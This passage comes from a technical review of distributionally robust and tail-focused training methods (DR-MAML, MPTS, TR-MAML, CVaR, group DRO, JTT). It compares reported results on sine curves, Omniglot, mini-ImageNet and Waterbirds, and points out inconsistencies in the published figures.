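4. Multiply its weight by the exponential of this number times the sampler's learning rate.

The division in the third step keeps examples from gaining weight just because they are drawn often. If 1,000 examples are equally likely to be drawn and the sampler draws one with a loss of 0.5, it divides 0.5 by 1/1,000 and records 500 for that example and zero for the rest. Over many draws, the example's recorded value averages 0.5, which is its actual loss.

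Probabilities calculated by dividing each weight by the total could exceed the limit of 1/k. To avoid this, Curi and colleagues use a determinantal point process, which here is a probability distribution over all sets of k examples. The probability of a set is proportional to the product of its members' weights. The sampler's probability for an example is the chance that the example is in the set, divided by k. Since that chance is at most 1, the sampler's probability is at most 1/k.

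For instance, with k = 2, one of ten examples might have a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. Nine pairs contain the heavy example, each with a product of 4, and 36 pairs do not, each with a product of 1. The heavy example is therefore in the set with probability 36/72 = 0.5, and the sampler draws it with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25. As its weight grows, the probability of drawing it approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it. Dividing each weight by the total weight would instead give the heavy example a probability of 4/13 ≈ 0.31, which would approach 1 as its weight grew.

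For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues bound the expected excess CVaR on the training set after T iterations by a term of order √(N log N / T) plus an optimisation error. Ignoring the constant, reducing the first term to 0.1 for 60,000 examples takes 66 million draws, or 1,100 passes through the data. The optimisation error comes from assuming an "oracle", a procedure that finds a θ with nearly the lowest loss for any weighting of the examples. Finding such a θ is in general NP-hard for non-convex losses. In practice, gradient descent replaces the oracle, as in most deep learning.

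The bound also depends on the game having an equilibrium in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Curi and colleagues state that compact sets of options guarantee one, but the square-root example has compact sets and no such equilibrium. In that example, an exact oracle would return θ = 0 or θ = 1 in every round, so every model in the run would have a worst loss of 1, although 0.71 is attainable. Averaged over the run, the loss on each task would be close to 0.5. For losses like these, the theory supports picking a model from the run at random for each use, but not keeping any single model.

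The method is computationally efficient because it trains on every example it draws and its memory use grows only in proportion to N. Like TR-MAML, however, it needs a fixed list of tasks that recur. If every task is new, as when amplitudes are drawn from a continuous range, a weight learned for one task is of no use later.

The weights can also become outdated. Losses are never negative, so a weight never falls. An example that was hard early in training keeps its high weight after the model has learned it, and its probability drops only as other weights grow. An example that becomes hard later gains weight only when the sampler draws it.

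### Predicting difficulty before measuring it

DR-MAML measures the loss on every candidate and then discards many of the results. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, use past losses to predict which candidates are worth training on. Their method, MPTS, requires each task to be described by numbers. For a sine wave these are the amplitude and phase, and for a simulated robot they can be its mass and target speed.

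The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that turns its input into a random code and generates outputs from that code. It trains on pairs of task descriptions and losses from earlier batches. Because the code is random, the predictor can generate several possible losses for the same task, which have a mean m and a standard deviation σ. To choose B tasks for an update, MPTS does the following:

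1. Train the predictor further on the losses from the last batch.
2. Draw a larger pool of candidate descriptions, for example 2B.
3. Predict m and σ for every candidate.
4. Give each candidate the score γ₀m + γ₁σ, where γ₀ and γ₁ are numbers set by the designer.
5. Pass on the B candidates with the highest scores.

Only these B tasks go through adaptation and training, and their measured losses become data for the predictor.

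The score includes the standard deviation so that the method tries tasks whose predicted losses are uncertain. Suppose one task has a predicted loss of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted loss of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Predicted loss alone would rank the first task higher, but with γ₀ = γ₁ = 1 the scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so the second ranks higher. If the second task turns out to be easy, the predictor learns that and its uncertainty there should shrink. Without the standard deviation term, the method might never try tasks in a hard region where the predicted loss is mistakenly low, and so never correct the prediction.

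Old losses are useful only if tasks that were hard before the last update are still hard after it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give a theorem that a small change in θ probably preserves the order of difficulty. To see why, suppose that moving θ by a distance d changes any task's loss by at most βd. Two tasks whose losses differ by more than 2βd then keep their order. With β = 5 and a step of length 0.01, this holds for any gap above 0.1. Tasks with closer losses may swap places, but confusing them does less harm.

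Stable rankings make prediction possible, but the network still has to learn them. On sine waves, the correlation between predicted and measured losses ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 and declined during training. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that it declined because the tasks' losses become less varied as the model converges. They computed the correlation within the selected batches, where predictions are all fairly high, so it may be stronger across the whole pool.

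The selected tasks are therefore not exactly the worst ones in the pool. Suppose four candidates have true losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 but predicted losses of 1.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Choosing the two with the highest predicted losses gives the first and the third, whose true losses average 1.2, whereas the true losses of the worst two average 1.5. The uncertainty term adds the same kind of error by design. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe MPTS as a biased surrogate for minimising the CVaR at α = 1 − B/(pool size), and prove that the approximation biases the gradient. Drawing more tasks in each batch would not remove this bias if the predictor kept producing the same errors.

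MPTS avoids evaluating the candidate tasks that it does not train on. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared it with selecting tasks by measured loss, as DR-MAML does, from a pool twice the size of the batch. The table gives the computational requirements of each method relative to ERM.

| Cost during training | Selection by measured loss | MPTS |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, running time | 1.70 | 1.14 |
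| Image classification, running time | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Image classification, memory | 1.61 | 1.01 |

Measuring twice as many tasks does not double the running time, because the discarded half does not need the final gradient. The added time is larger for sine waves, where evaluating each candidate requires a gradient step to adapt to it. In robotics, the robot or its simulator must carry out a task to evaluate it, so predicting the result instead saves more than computing time.

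Predictions take little compute, so the pool of candidate tasks can be very large, but with a fixed batch size B, a larger pool narrows the tail selected for training. A pool of 2B tasks targets the worst half, and a pool of 8B targets the worst eighth. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that moderately larger pools lowered the average error on sine waves, but that a pool of 8B made performance worse, which they attribute to training too much on a few regions of the task space. Considering more candidates without narrowing the tail requires training on more tasks in each update.

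## What experiments across many tasks measured

In the main comparisons of these methods, Collins and colleagues tested TR-MAML against MAML in 2020, and Wang and colleagues added DR-MAML on the same benchmarks in 2023. Both used small networks, with two hidden layers for curves and four convolutional layers for images, so the results may not carry over to today's large models. Apart from one misprint, the 2023 paper's average and worst-task results for MAML and TR-MAML match the 2020 figures exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore probably copied them instead of training those models again, which matters wherever the methods' results differ only slightly.

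### Sine curves

Each task is again a narrow range of amplitudes. Training uses 95 easy ranges, with amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05, and 5 hard ones, from 4.95 to 5. Large waves are taller and less smooth, which makes them harder to fit. The test covers all 490 ranges from 0.1 to 5. The models had no training on 390 of these, which lie between the easy and the hard ranges.

The table gives the squared error after one gradient step on five or ten points.

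| Method | Mean, 5 points | Worst range, 5 points | Mean, 10 points | Worst range, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 3.89 ± 0.83 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 2.57 ± 0.70 |
| TR-MAML | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 2.82 ± 0.35 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.43 |
| DR-MAML | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 2.91 ± 0.46 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 1.70 ± 0.17 |

For comparison, a flat line at zero has a mean loss of about 4.25 on this test.

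With five points, TR-MAML lowers the worst loss by 28% and raises the mean loss by 7%. With ten points, the worst loss falls by 35% and the mean rises by 17%. The losses also become much more equal. Their standard deviation across the 490 ranges falls from 0.88 to 0.43 with five points, and from 0.54 to 0.25 with ten. DR-MAML lowers the worst loss by about as much as TR-MAML does, and its mean loss is lower than MAML's.

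The misprint makes DR-MAML's worst loss with five points look much higher than TR-MAML's. Wang and colleagues give TR-MAML's as 2.28, where Collins and colleagues have 2.82. DR-MAML's 2.91 is 28% higher than the misprinted figure, which fits the later paper's description of DR-MAML as intermediate in the worst case, but only 3% higher than 2.82, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The two methods are also nearly equal on the worst 30% of ranges with five points, at 1.76 for DR-MAML and 1.79 for TR-MAML. With ten points, DR-MAML is ahead, at 0.96 against 1.27 ± 0.28.

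TR-MAML makes losses more equal across tasks but raises them on the small waves, which are easier. In the one run that Wang and colleagues plotted, MAML had high losses at amplitudes above 2. Both robust methods reduced these losses, but TR-MAML did worse on the easy waves. A reviewer of the paper by Collins and colleagues had predicted this. Once the loss on an easy task falls below the loss on a hard one, the worst-case objective puts the weight back on the hard task, so the model never gets as good at the easy task as it could.

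The worst-range column is less reliable than it looks because Collins and colleagues estimated the 490 losses from 5,000 waves, about ten per range, and then took the highest. If every range had a true loss of 1.0 and the waves within a range varied with a standard deviation of 1.0, the highest estimate would be about 1.95 because of noise. The estimated mean of the worst 30% would be much closer to the true value, at about 1.36. This error inflates the worst loss more for a model whose losses vary more from wave to wave, so part of the gap between MAML and TR-MAML could be noise if MAML's losses vary more within a range than TR-MAML's.

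### The tail share and the batch size

DR-MAML's results depend on α. On the sine curves, both the mean and the CVaR approached TR-MAML's as α rose, but results changed little as long as α was at most 0.8. DR-MAML did not always beat TR-MAML on the CVaR across the values of α. On photographs, every measure declined sharply once α exceeded 0.5. Each batch of photograph tasks contained only four tasks, so α = 0.7 leaves a single task for each update. Wang and colleagues suggest that updates from so few tasks are unstable and that the quantile estimates are poor.

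On the sine curves, increasing the batch size lowered the mean loss up to a point, then raised it. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better estimates of the VaR. Larger batches are also more likely to include tasks from the hard ranges. These make up 5% of the training tasks, so a batch of 25 contains none of them 28% of the time, and a batch of 50 contains none 8% of the time. On images, the batch size had no clear effect.

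### Handwritten characters

The Omniglot experiments use 25 alphabets for training and 20 new ones for testing. In a "20-way 1-shot" problem, the model sees one image of each of 20 characters from the same alphabet and must then identify further images of them. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows Collins and colleagues' accuracies in per cent. One training average weights each alphabet by the number of different problems it can form, and the other weights all alphabets equally.

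| Problem | Method | Training alphabets, weighted mean | Training alphabets, equal mean | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, mean | Worst new alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | MAML | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| 5-way 1-shot | TR-MAML | 97.4 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| 20-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.2 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
| 20-way 1-shot | TR-MAML | 92.2 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
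| 20-way 5-shot | MAML | 99.7 | 86.4 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| 20-way 5-shot | TR-MAML | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

In the 20-way 1-shot setting, MAML's average accuracy is 99.2%, but its accuracy on one of its training alphabets is only 33.9%. Counting the alphabets equally lowers the average to 76.5%, so MAML must have done badly on several others too.

The cause is that MAML samples alphabets in proportion to the number of possible problems each contains, which favours large alphabets far more strongly in 20-way problems than in 5-way ones. There are about 340 times as many ways to choose 20 characters from 50 as from 40, and 1.6 million times as many as from 30. Training used 480,000 problems (60,000 batches of eight), so if the collection includes an alphabet of 50 characters, an alphabet of 30 would appear less than once on average in the entire run. The small "training" alphabets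 are therefore practically new to the model, and its worst accuracy on them is even lower than on the alphabets that really are new.

In 5-way problems, an alphabet of 50 characters is only about 15 times as likely to be drawn as one of 30, so MAML reaches 82.4% accuracy even on its worst training alphabet.

### Even sampling or the worst-case objective?

In these experiments, TR-MAML both uses the worst-case objective and draws all alphabets with equal probability, which gives each of the 25 about 19,200 problems. Separating the effects of these two changes would require training MAML for the ordinary mean on evenly drawn alphabets. The preprint by Collins and colleagues does not include this comparison. A reviewer had expected it and thought that a plain average over tasks might also fix the neglect of rare tasks. After seeing the reply to the review, the reviewer still recommended adding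 the comparison.

The existing results are consistent with sampling playing an important role. TR-MAML's advantage on the worst training alphabet grows as MAML's sampling becomes more lopsided, from 12.6 points for 5-way 1-shot problems to 35.0 for 10-way and 48.5 for 20-way. However, problems with more characters are harder and leave more room for improvement, which could also explain the trend.

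The sine experiment tests the objective more cleanly than Omniglot does, because both methods draw amplitudes evenly from the same training ranges. Its 28% and 35% reductions in the worst loss are therefore evidence that the worst-case objective helps by itself. The far larger gains on Omniglot show only that combining the objective with even sampling works. If sampling tasks evenly turned out to provide most of the benefit, it would be the better choice for many users, since it needs no task weights or min-max training.

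DR-MAML's results on Omniglot are mixed. In the 20-way setting, Wang and colleagues report 57.9% accuracy on the worst training alphabet, 24 points above MAML but well below TR-MAML's 82.4%. On new alphabets, DR-MAML has about the same mean as TR-MAML (74.6% against 74.3%) but a lower worst result (51.0% against 58.4%). It also does worse than TR-MAML on the worst half of the alphabets, which is what it trains for, and Wang and colleagues call this surprising. On the training alphabets in the 5-way setting, DR-MAML scores 95.1% on the worst half, below TR-MAML's 96.5% and MAML's 96.9%.

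Some of these figures are inconsistent with each other. In the 20-way setting on training alphabets, MAML's worst half is reported to average 80.9%. Even if the other half were perfect, the overall mean could be at most 90.5%, but the same row gives 99.2%. The equally weighted mean of 76.5% does not fit either, because the worst half cannot average more than the mean of both halves. DR-MAML's worst-half average of 84.8% is also too low for its reported mean of 99.6%. The worst-half figures probably come from separate evaluations with different weights, so it is safer to compare methods within a column than to compare the columns with each other.

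### Photographs in random groups

*mini*-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 100 classes. The experiment divides 64 of them at random into eight training groups of six to ten classes, and the other 36 into four test groups. Each group is a task. In each problem, the model sees one photograph from each of five classes in the same group, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues give these accuracies in per cent:

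| Method | Training groups, mean | Training groups, worst half | Worst training group | New groups, mean | New groups, worst half | Worst new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1 | 63.2 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| TR-MAML | 63.2 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 |
| DR-MAML | 70.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 47.1 |

DR-MAML achieves its best results on the training groups, where it keeps MAML's average and raises the worst group's result by 15.4 points. TR-MAML is the method designed to improve the worst group, but its worst result is lower than DR-MAML's, and its average is about 7 points below MAML's.

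Sampling may again be part of the explanation. There are 6 ways to choose five classes from a group of six and 252 from a group of ten. If problems were sampled in proportion to these numbers, the smallest training group would supply 0.9% of them and the largest 38%. Wang and colleagues do not specify which proportions DR-MAML used here.

On the four new groups, DR-MAML beats MAML by 2.8 points on the mean and by 2.4 points on the worst group, but its results are no more equal across groups than MAML's. There was little inequality to remove, since MAML's worst new group is only 1.9 points below its average. Such a small gap is expected because the groups are random and differ only by chance, whereas alphabets, patients or roads can differ in more systematic ways.

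MAML scored lower on the worst half of the new groups (44.6%) than on the worst group (44.7%). This is impossible within one evaluation, because the worst half is the average of two groups and neither can score below the worst group. Averaging over several runs does not explain the discrepancy, since the same inequality holds in each run. The difference is tiny, but it is further evidence that the columns come from different evaluations.

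### Random curves and a moving point

Wang and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments. One used a conditional neural process, a network that turns the example points into a summary vector and predicts the rest of the curve from it without gradient steps. The curves were smooth random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, so they varied more than sine waves. The score was the log-likelihood, which rises with the probability the model gave to the true points.

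In the other experiment, a point on a plane learns to move to a goal, and each goal is a task. The score is a reward, and higher scores are better in both experiments. DR training used the worst half of the tasks.

| Objective | Curves, mean | Curves, worst half | Worst curve | Goals, mean | Goals, worst half | Worst goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.22 | −0.50 | −1.35 | −16.6 | −24.2 | −46.9 |
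| Worst case | −0.80 | −0.87 | −1.08 | −36.8 | −52.1 | −81.3 |
| CVaR | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.74 | −15.3 | −21.6 | −46.7 |

(The original table for the goals labels two of its rows with the names of the curve-fitting methods. The order here follows the accompanying text.)

Training on the worst half (CVaR) improved the tail in both experiments without lowering the mean. It made no real difference to the worst goal, where the difference of 0.2 points is far smaller than the uncertainty of 3 to 4 points. On curves, worst-case training improved the worst result less than CVaR training did and lowered the mean a great deal. On goals, it made even the worst result much worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

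This failure may not apply to the original TR-MAML. Wang and colleagues describe that method as training on the worst task in each batch, rather than adjusting a weight for every task. If the experiment used only the worst goal in each batch, the poor result may come from updating on one noisy task at a time.

### Why the average sometimes improves

If MAML found the best parameters for its objective, no other method could achieve a lower mean loss over the training distribution. When a method with a different aim has a better average, the cause must therefore be a different mix of tasks at test time, overfitting, imperfect optimisation or an unequal comparison.

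The mix of tasks in the sine experiment differs greatly between training and testing. Amplitudes above 1.05 make up 5% of the training tasks and 81% of the test tasks. With a tail share of 0.3, the CVaR objective can raise the weight of the five hard ranges from 5% to almost 17%, which moves the training mix towards the test mix. Wang and colleagues give the shift between training and testing as a likely reason for DR-MAML's lower mean. The training curves from Collins and colleagues fit this explanation. TR-MAML's average was clearly worse than MAML's on the training ranges but nearly equal to it on the test ranges.

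However, shift can't explain every improvement in the mean. The mean improved by 8% in the experiment with moving points, for which Wang and colleagues mention no difference between training and test goals.

Overfitting is a plausible reason for MAML's lower mean on image tasks. A reviewer of Collins and colleagues' paper found it strange that TR-MAML had the higher mean on Omniglot, suspected that MAML had overfitted its training tasks, and recommended a comparison with a regularised version of MAML. The meta-review also listed this result as an open concern and asked for further analysis. On *mini*-ImageNet, MAML's accuracy drops by 23.5 points from the training groups to the new ones, while TR-MAML's drops by 14.7. The 20-way Omniglot results suggest, more specifically, that MAML learns a few large alphabets extremely well and the others hardly at all. TR-MAML's advantage can disappear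 when the sampling is less uneven. Its mean on new alphabets was 0.4 points below MAML's for 5-way 1-shot problems and 2.3 points below for 10-way 1-shot problems.

Worst-case training usually lowered average performance on the training tasks, but on new tasks it improved the average in the 20-way Omniglot settings and on *mini*-ImageNet. These improvements contradict the claim by Lv and colleagues that worst-case training inevitably sacrifices too much average performance.

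DR-MAML had the advantage of larger batches in some comparisons with TR-MAML. Wang and colleagues used batches of 50 tasks for five-point sine curves, 16 for Omniglot and 4 for *mini*-ImageNet, while TR-MAML's batches contained 25, 8 and 2. On images, both methods updated on the same number of tasks, but DR-MAML selected its tasks from a batch twice as large. With ten-point sine curves, both used batches of 25, and DR-MAML updated on only seven or eight of those tasks. Its mean was still lower than MAML's, at 0.54 against 0.66, so larger batches cannot explain that difference. However, the difference is smaller than MAML's margin of error, 0.16.

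Tuning is another possible reason. Wang and colleagues chose α for the sine curves and Omniglot by watching the average performance in training, whereas MAML has no α to tune. Across the two sine settings, the four Omniglot comparisons and the two on *mini*-ImageNet, DR-MAML has the best mean in seven cases out of eight but the best CVaR in only five. Choosing α for the mean could explain why a method that trains for the CVaR was more often best on the mean.

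The copied baselines make these results harder to judge. Wang and colleagues state that every method adapted with one gradient step, but the older *mini*-ImageNet results came from runs with five. For the sine curves, their main text gives phases from 0 to 2π, as in the original experiment, but their appendix gives 0 to π. If they used the smaller range, DR-MAML had an easier problem than the methods it was compared with.

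A comparison within their own setup is more informative. They trained another version of DR-MAML that weights each task by the exponential of its loss, as in exponential tilting, instead of dropping the tasks below a threshold. On five-point sine curves, its mean loss was 0.91, close to the standard version's 0.89, but its worst loss was 3.57 against 2.91. With ten points, its mean was 0.61 against 0.54. On the training groups of *mini*-ImageNet, the worst result was 56.6% with exponential weights and 63.4% with the standard method, while on the new groups the two were within half a point of each other. So how hard tasks are selected can affect the worst results considerably. The similar means on five-point curves might reflect a general benefit of emphasising hard tasks, or something else about this setup that would also have helped MAML. Retraining MAML with the same code and batch size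 would distinguish between these explanations.

### Few runs and few test tasks

Collins and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals after the ± sign, but Wang and colleagues reprint the same numbers as standard deviations. For five runs, the half-width of a 95% interval based on the t-distribution is about 1.2 standard deviations, so the mistake is minor. For three runs, as on Omniglot, the half-width is about 2.5 standard deviations, so the mistake makes the older methods look much more variable than they were. The two versions of the TR-MAML paper also give different numbers of runs for the sine table, three in one and five in the other.

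Some differences are too large for any of this to matter, such as the 48.5-point improvement on Omniglot's worst training alphabet, where the margins are 2 to 3 points. In the sine results, TR-MAML reduces the worst loss by 1.07, with a standard error of about 0.46 if the intervals are 1.96 standard errors. The true reduction is then probably between 0.2 and 2.0, so the improvement is likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain. The 0.09 difference between TR-MAML and DR-MAML gives no reason to prefer either.

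These margins cover only the variation from retraining and testing on the same tasks, not how the result might differ with other alphabets or other groups of classes. Running the experiment three times did not add to the four groups tested. The meta-review of Collins and colleagues raised this problem, noting that eight training tasks and four test tasks were far from the usual setup.

A small test set especially limits claims about the tail. Four tasks drawn independently have a 66% chance of including none from the worst tenth of all tasks, and 20 tasks still have a 12% chance. The "worst half" on *mini*-ImageNet is an average over two groups of nine classes, so the experiment can show whether DR-MAML raised the lower scores among the four groups tested, but not how the model would do on a rare and much harder group.

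## When aiming at the tail brings no gain or does harm

Training on the worst tasks improved the worst results in most of the few-shot experiments. In other settings, aiming at the tail does no better than ERM, or does worse. Much of the research on these failures defines the tail as the worst single examples, such as one photograph, or the worst named groups of examples, instead of the worst tasks, and some of the results depend on that choice.

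### Right-or-wrong scoring

If a classifier's answer on an example is simply right or wrong, its loss is 0 or 1, and its mean loss is its error rate e. The CVaR over examples then depends only on e:

CVaR = min(1, e/s).

The proof uses the reweighting form, in which the CVaR is the highest mean loss possible without multiplying any example's probability by more than 1/s. Moving probability onto wrong answers raises the mean, and it doesn't matter which ones, because they all have a loss of 1. Their total probability can grow to e/s if e is at most s, and to 1 if e is larger, which makes the mean loss 1.

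This expression never falls as e rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest error rate is s or more, every classifier has a CVaR of 1. For example, with s = 0.1, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has the same CVaR as one that is wrong 50% of the time.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gave this short proof, which extends a result from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016). The earlier result covers a broad family of DRO objectives, including those with a χ² or Kullback–Leibler limit. The χ²-DRO objective with radius ρ also rises with the error rate e, and equals e + √(2ρe(1 − e)) until it reaches 1. With a radius of 2, it is 0.49 for an error rate of 5% and 0.70 for 10%.

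In practice, people train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Two classifiers with the same mean cross-entropy can have different CVaRs, so tail training can produce a different classifier from ERM. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues proved that any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM can settle if it uses a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily reducing the number of wrong answers. In regression, where people usually judge the model by the same loss they train it on, the steeper loss can make the model more robust.

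Their experiments with linear classifiers support this. DRO over single examples had a higher test error rate than ERM on all eight datasets, by between 0.1 points (15.4% against 15.3%) and 5.6 points (30.8% against 25.2%). By the theorem, DRO therefore never had the lower worst-case error rate either, although it was meant to reduce that rate.

However, the theorem is about the classifier with the fewest errors, and ERM on cross-entropy may not find it. A tail-trained classifier can have a lower CVaR than the ERM classifier, but only if it also has a lower error rate.

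### Randomising over several classifiers

Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by drawing one of several models at random for each answer. The expected loss on an example is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every example. Any one of these models has a CVaR of 1 for the worst 10% of examples. Drawing a model at random gives an expected loss of 0.2 on half of the examples and 0 on the other half, so the CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average error stays at 10%.

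The improvement comes from averaging over the models before taking the tail. About a tenth of the answers in any one round are still wrong. A single model would get the same tenth of the examples wrong every time, but here the errors are spread over half of the examples, each with a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. Spreading the risk can be fairer when the examples are people, but it also creates a loophole. The paper gives the case of a credit card applicant who reapplies until the random draw comes out in their favour.

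In this case, a majority vote of the five models would be better than randomising because it would be right on every example. ERM would choose it too if it were among the available classifiers. Randomising is more useful when most of the models are wrong on the same example, since a vote would then also be wrong.

To obtain suitable models, the paper uses boosting, which trains models one after another on changing weights:

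1. Give all n examples equal weight and train a model for the weighted mean loss.
2. Multiply the weight of every example that the model got wrong by a constant, and train the next model with the new weights.
3. After T models, choose the probabilities for drawing them that minimise the CVaR on validation data.

If every model has a weighted error of at most g, choosing at random with equal probability among about log(n)/(2δ²) models brings the CVaR on the n training examples to at most g + δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1, this takes about 540 models. Zhai and colleagues trained 50 or 100 per dataset, starting each from a partly trained network to save time. On all four datasets, the CVaR for small tail shares was much lower than that of a single ERM model. For large tail shares, the third step put almost all the probability on the first model, an ordinary ERM model.

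### Why the result does not carry over to tasks

A task's loss is usually an average over many examples, so it can lie between 0 and 1 even if each answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks. Model A is wrong on 10% of the examples in every task. Model B is wrong on 5% in nine tasks and on 46% in the tenth. B has the lower mean error, 9.1% against 10%, so minimising the mean favours B. But B's error on the worst tenth of tasks is 46%, compared with 10% for A, so minimising the CVaR over tasks favours A.

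If we take the tail over single examples rather than over tasks, the CVaR for s = 0.1 is 1 for A and 0.91 for B, so B is better by this measure, as it is by the mean. The tail objective is useful here only because the examples are grouped into tasks.

Hu and colleagues use the same fact to repair DRO. They let the weights vary between groups but keep the relative weights within each group fixed, so their equivalence theorems no longer hold. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, this raised the average error from 14.3% under ERM to 19.3%, but lowered the error under the least favourable mix of classes from 36.6% to 22.5%. The equivalence returns if each task is a single question with a right or wrong answer.

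### Models that fit every training example

Large neural networks can often bring the loss on every training example close to zero. The mean, the CVaR and the worst group's loss are then all close to zero too, so such models score almost equally well on any of these objectives, even if they perform very differently on new data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this with three datasets that each contain a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are especially common in the contradictions. The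 table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the model fits the data | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

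In the first row, every model had at least 99% accuracy on its worst training group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this situation. Their results support this for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO is almost 17 points ahead. Many different sets of parameters can fit the training data, and the task weights used during training can affect which set the model ends up with.

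The other two rows use regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form is a penalty that adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised this multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Once the model can no longer fit everything, the objective determines which examples it fits. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. On both image datasets, regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy and raised group DRO's. A stronger penalty did not help the language model used for MultiNLI, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM's.

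Accuracy on small groups can still drop between training and new data. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training examples and C is a tuned constant. The added term is larger for small groups, so training has to push their losses lower than those of large groups. This adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

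They also compared a worst-case objective with an ordinary mean over evenly sampled groups, which the Omniglot experiments did not do. With all methods tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% with even sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Even sampling therefore achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM on both image datasets, which makes it more plausible that even sampling also accounts for much of TR-MAML's gain on Omniglot. On MultiNLI, however, even sampling reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

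### Finding the neglected groups without labels

Unlike group DRO, CVaR and the method in *Just Train Twice* (JTT) need no group labels for the training data. Liu and colleagues first train an ERM model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the full dataset with those examples repeated many times. The table gives their results for the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. In CivilComments, the model has to identify toxic online comments.

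| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| CVaR | 75.9 (96.0) | 64.4 (82.5) | 68.0 (82.0) | 60.5 (92.5) |
| JTT | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

These figures date from 2021, so they reflect the methods of that time. The CVaR objective helped only slightly on three of the datasets. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points but lowered average accuracy by 13, and JTT and group DRO both beat CVaR on both measures. On CivilComments, simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO.

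Liu and colleagues found that the CVaR's tail kept changing during training. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the tail varied between 1% and 10%, compared with 19% of JTT's fixed list. To test whether this mattered, they updated JTT's list during training. The worst group's accuracy was 77.1% when they updated the list every 10 epochs (passes through the data) and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. The trend was not entirely consistent, since updating every 20 epochs gave 72.1%, and they ran this test only on Waterbirds.

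On CelebA, the best tail share was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men in the training data, but the tail contained only 13% of them. JTT's much longer list contained nearly 95%. CVaR is still an upper bound on that group's mean loss, but most of the training effort went to other examples.

The methods in the table that train without group labels still depend on some labels, because Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of training with a labelled validation set. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA for CVaR, and to 62.5% and 40.6% for JTT. All four are below ERM's results when its settings were chosen for the worst group. The validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled examples, but only 76.0% with half as many.

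### Corrupted data

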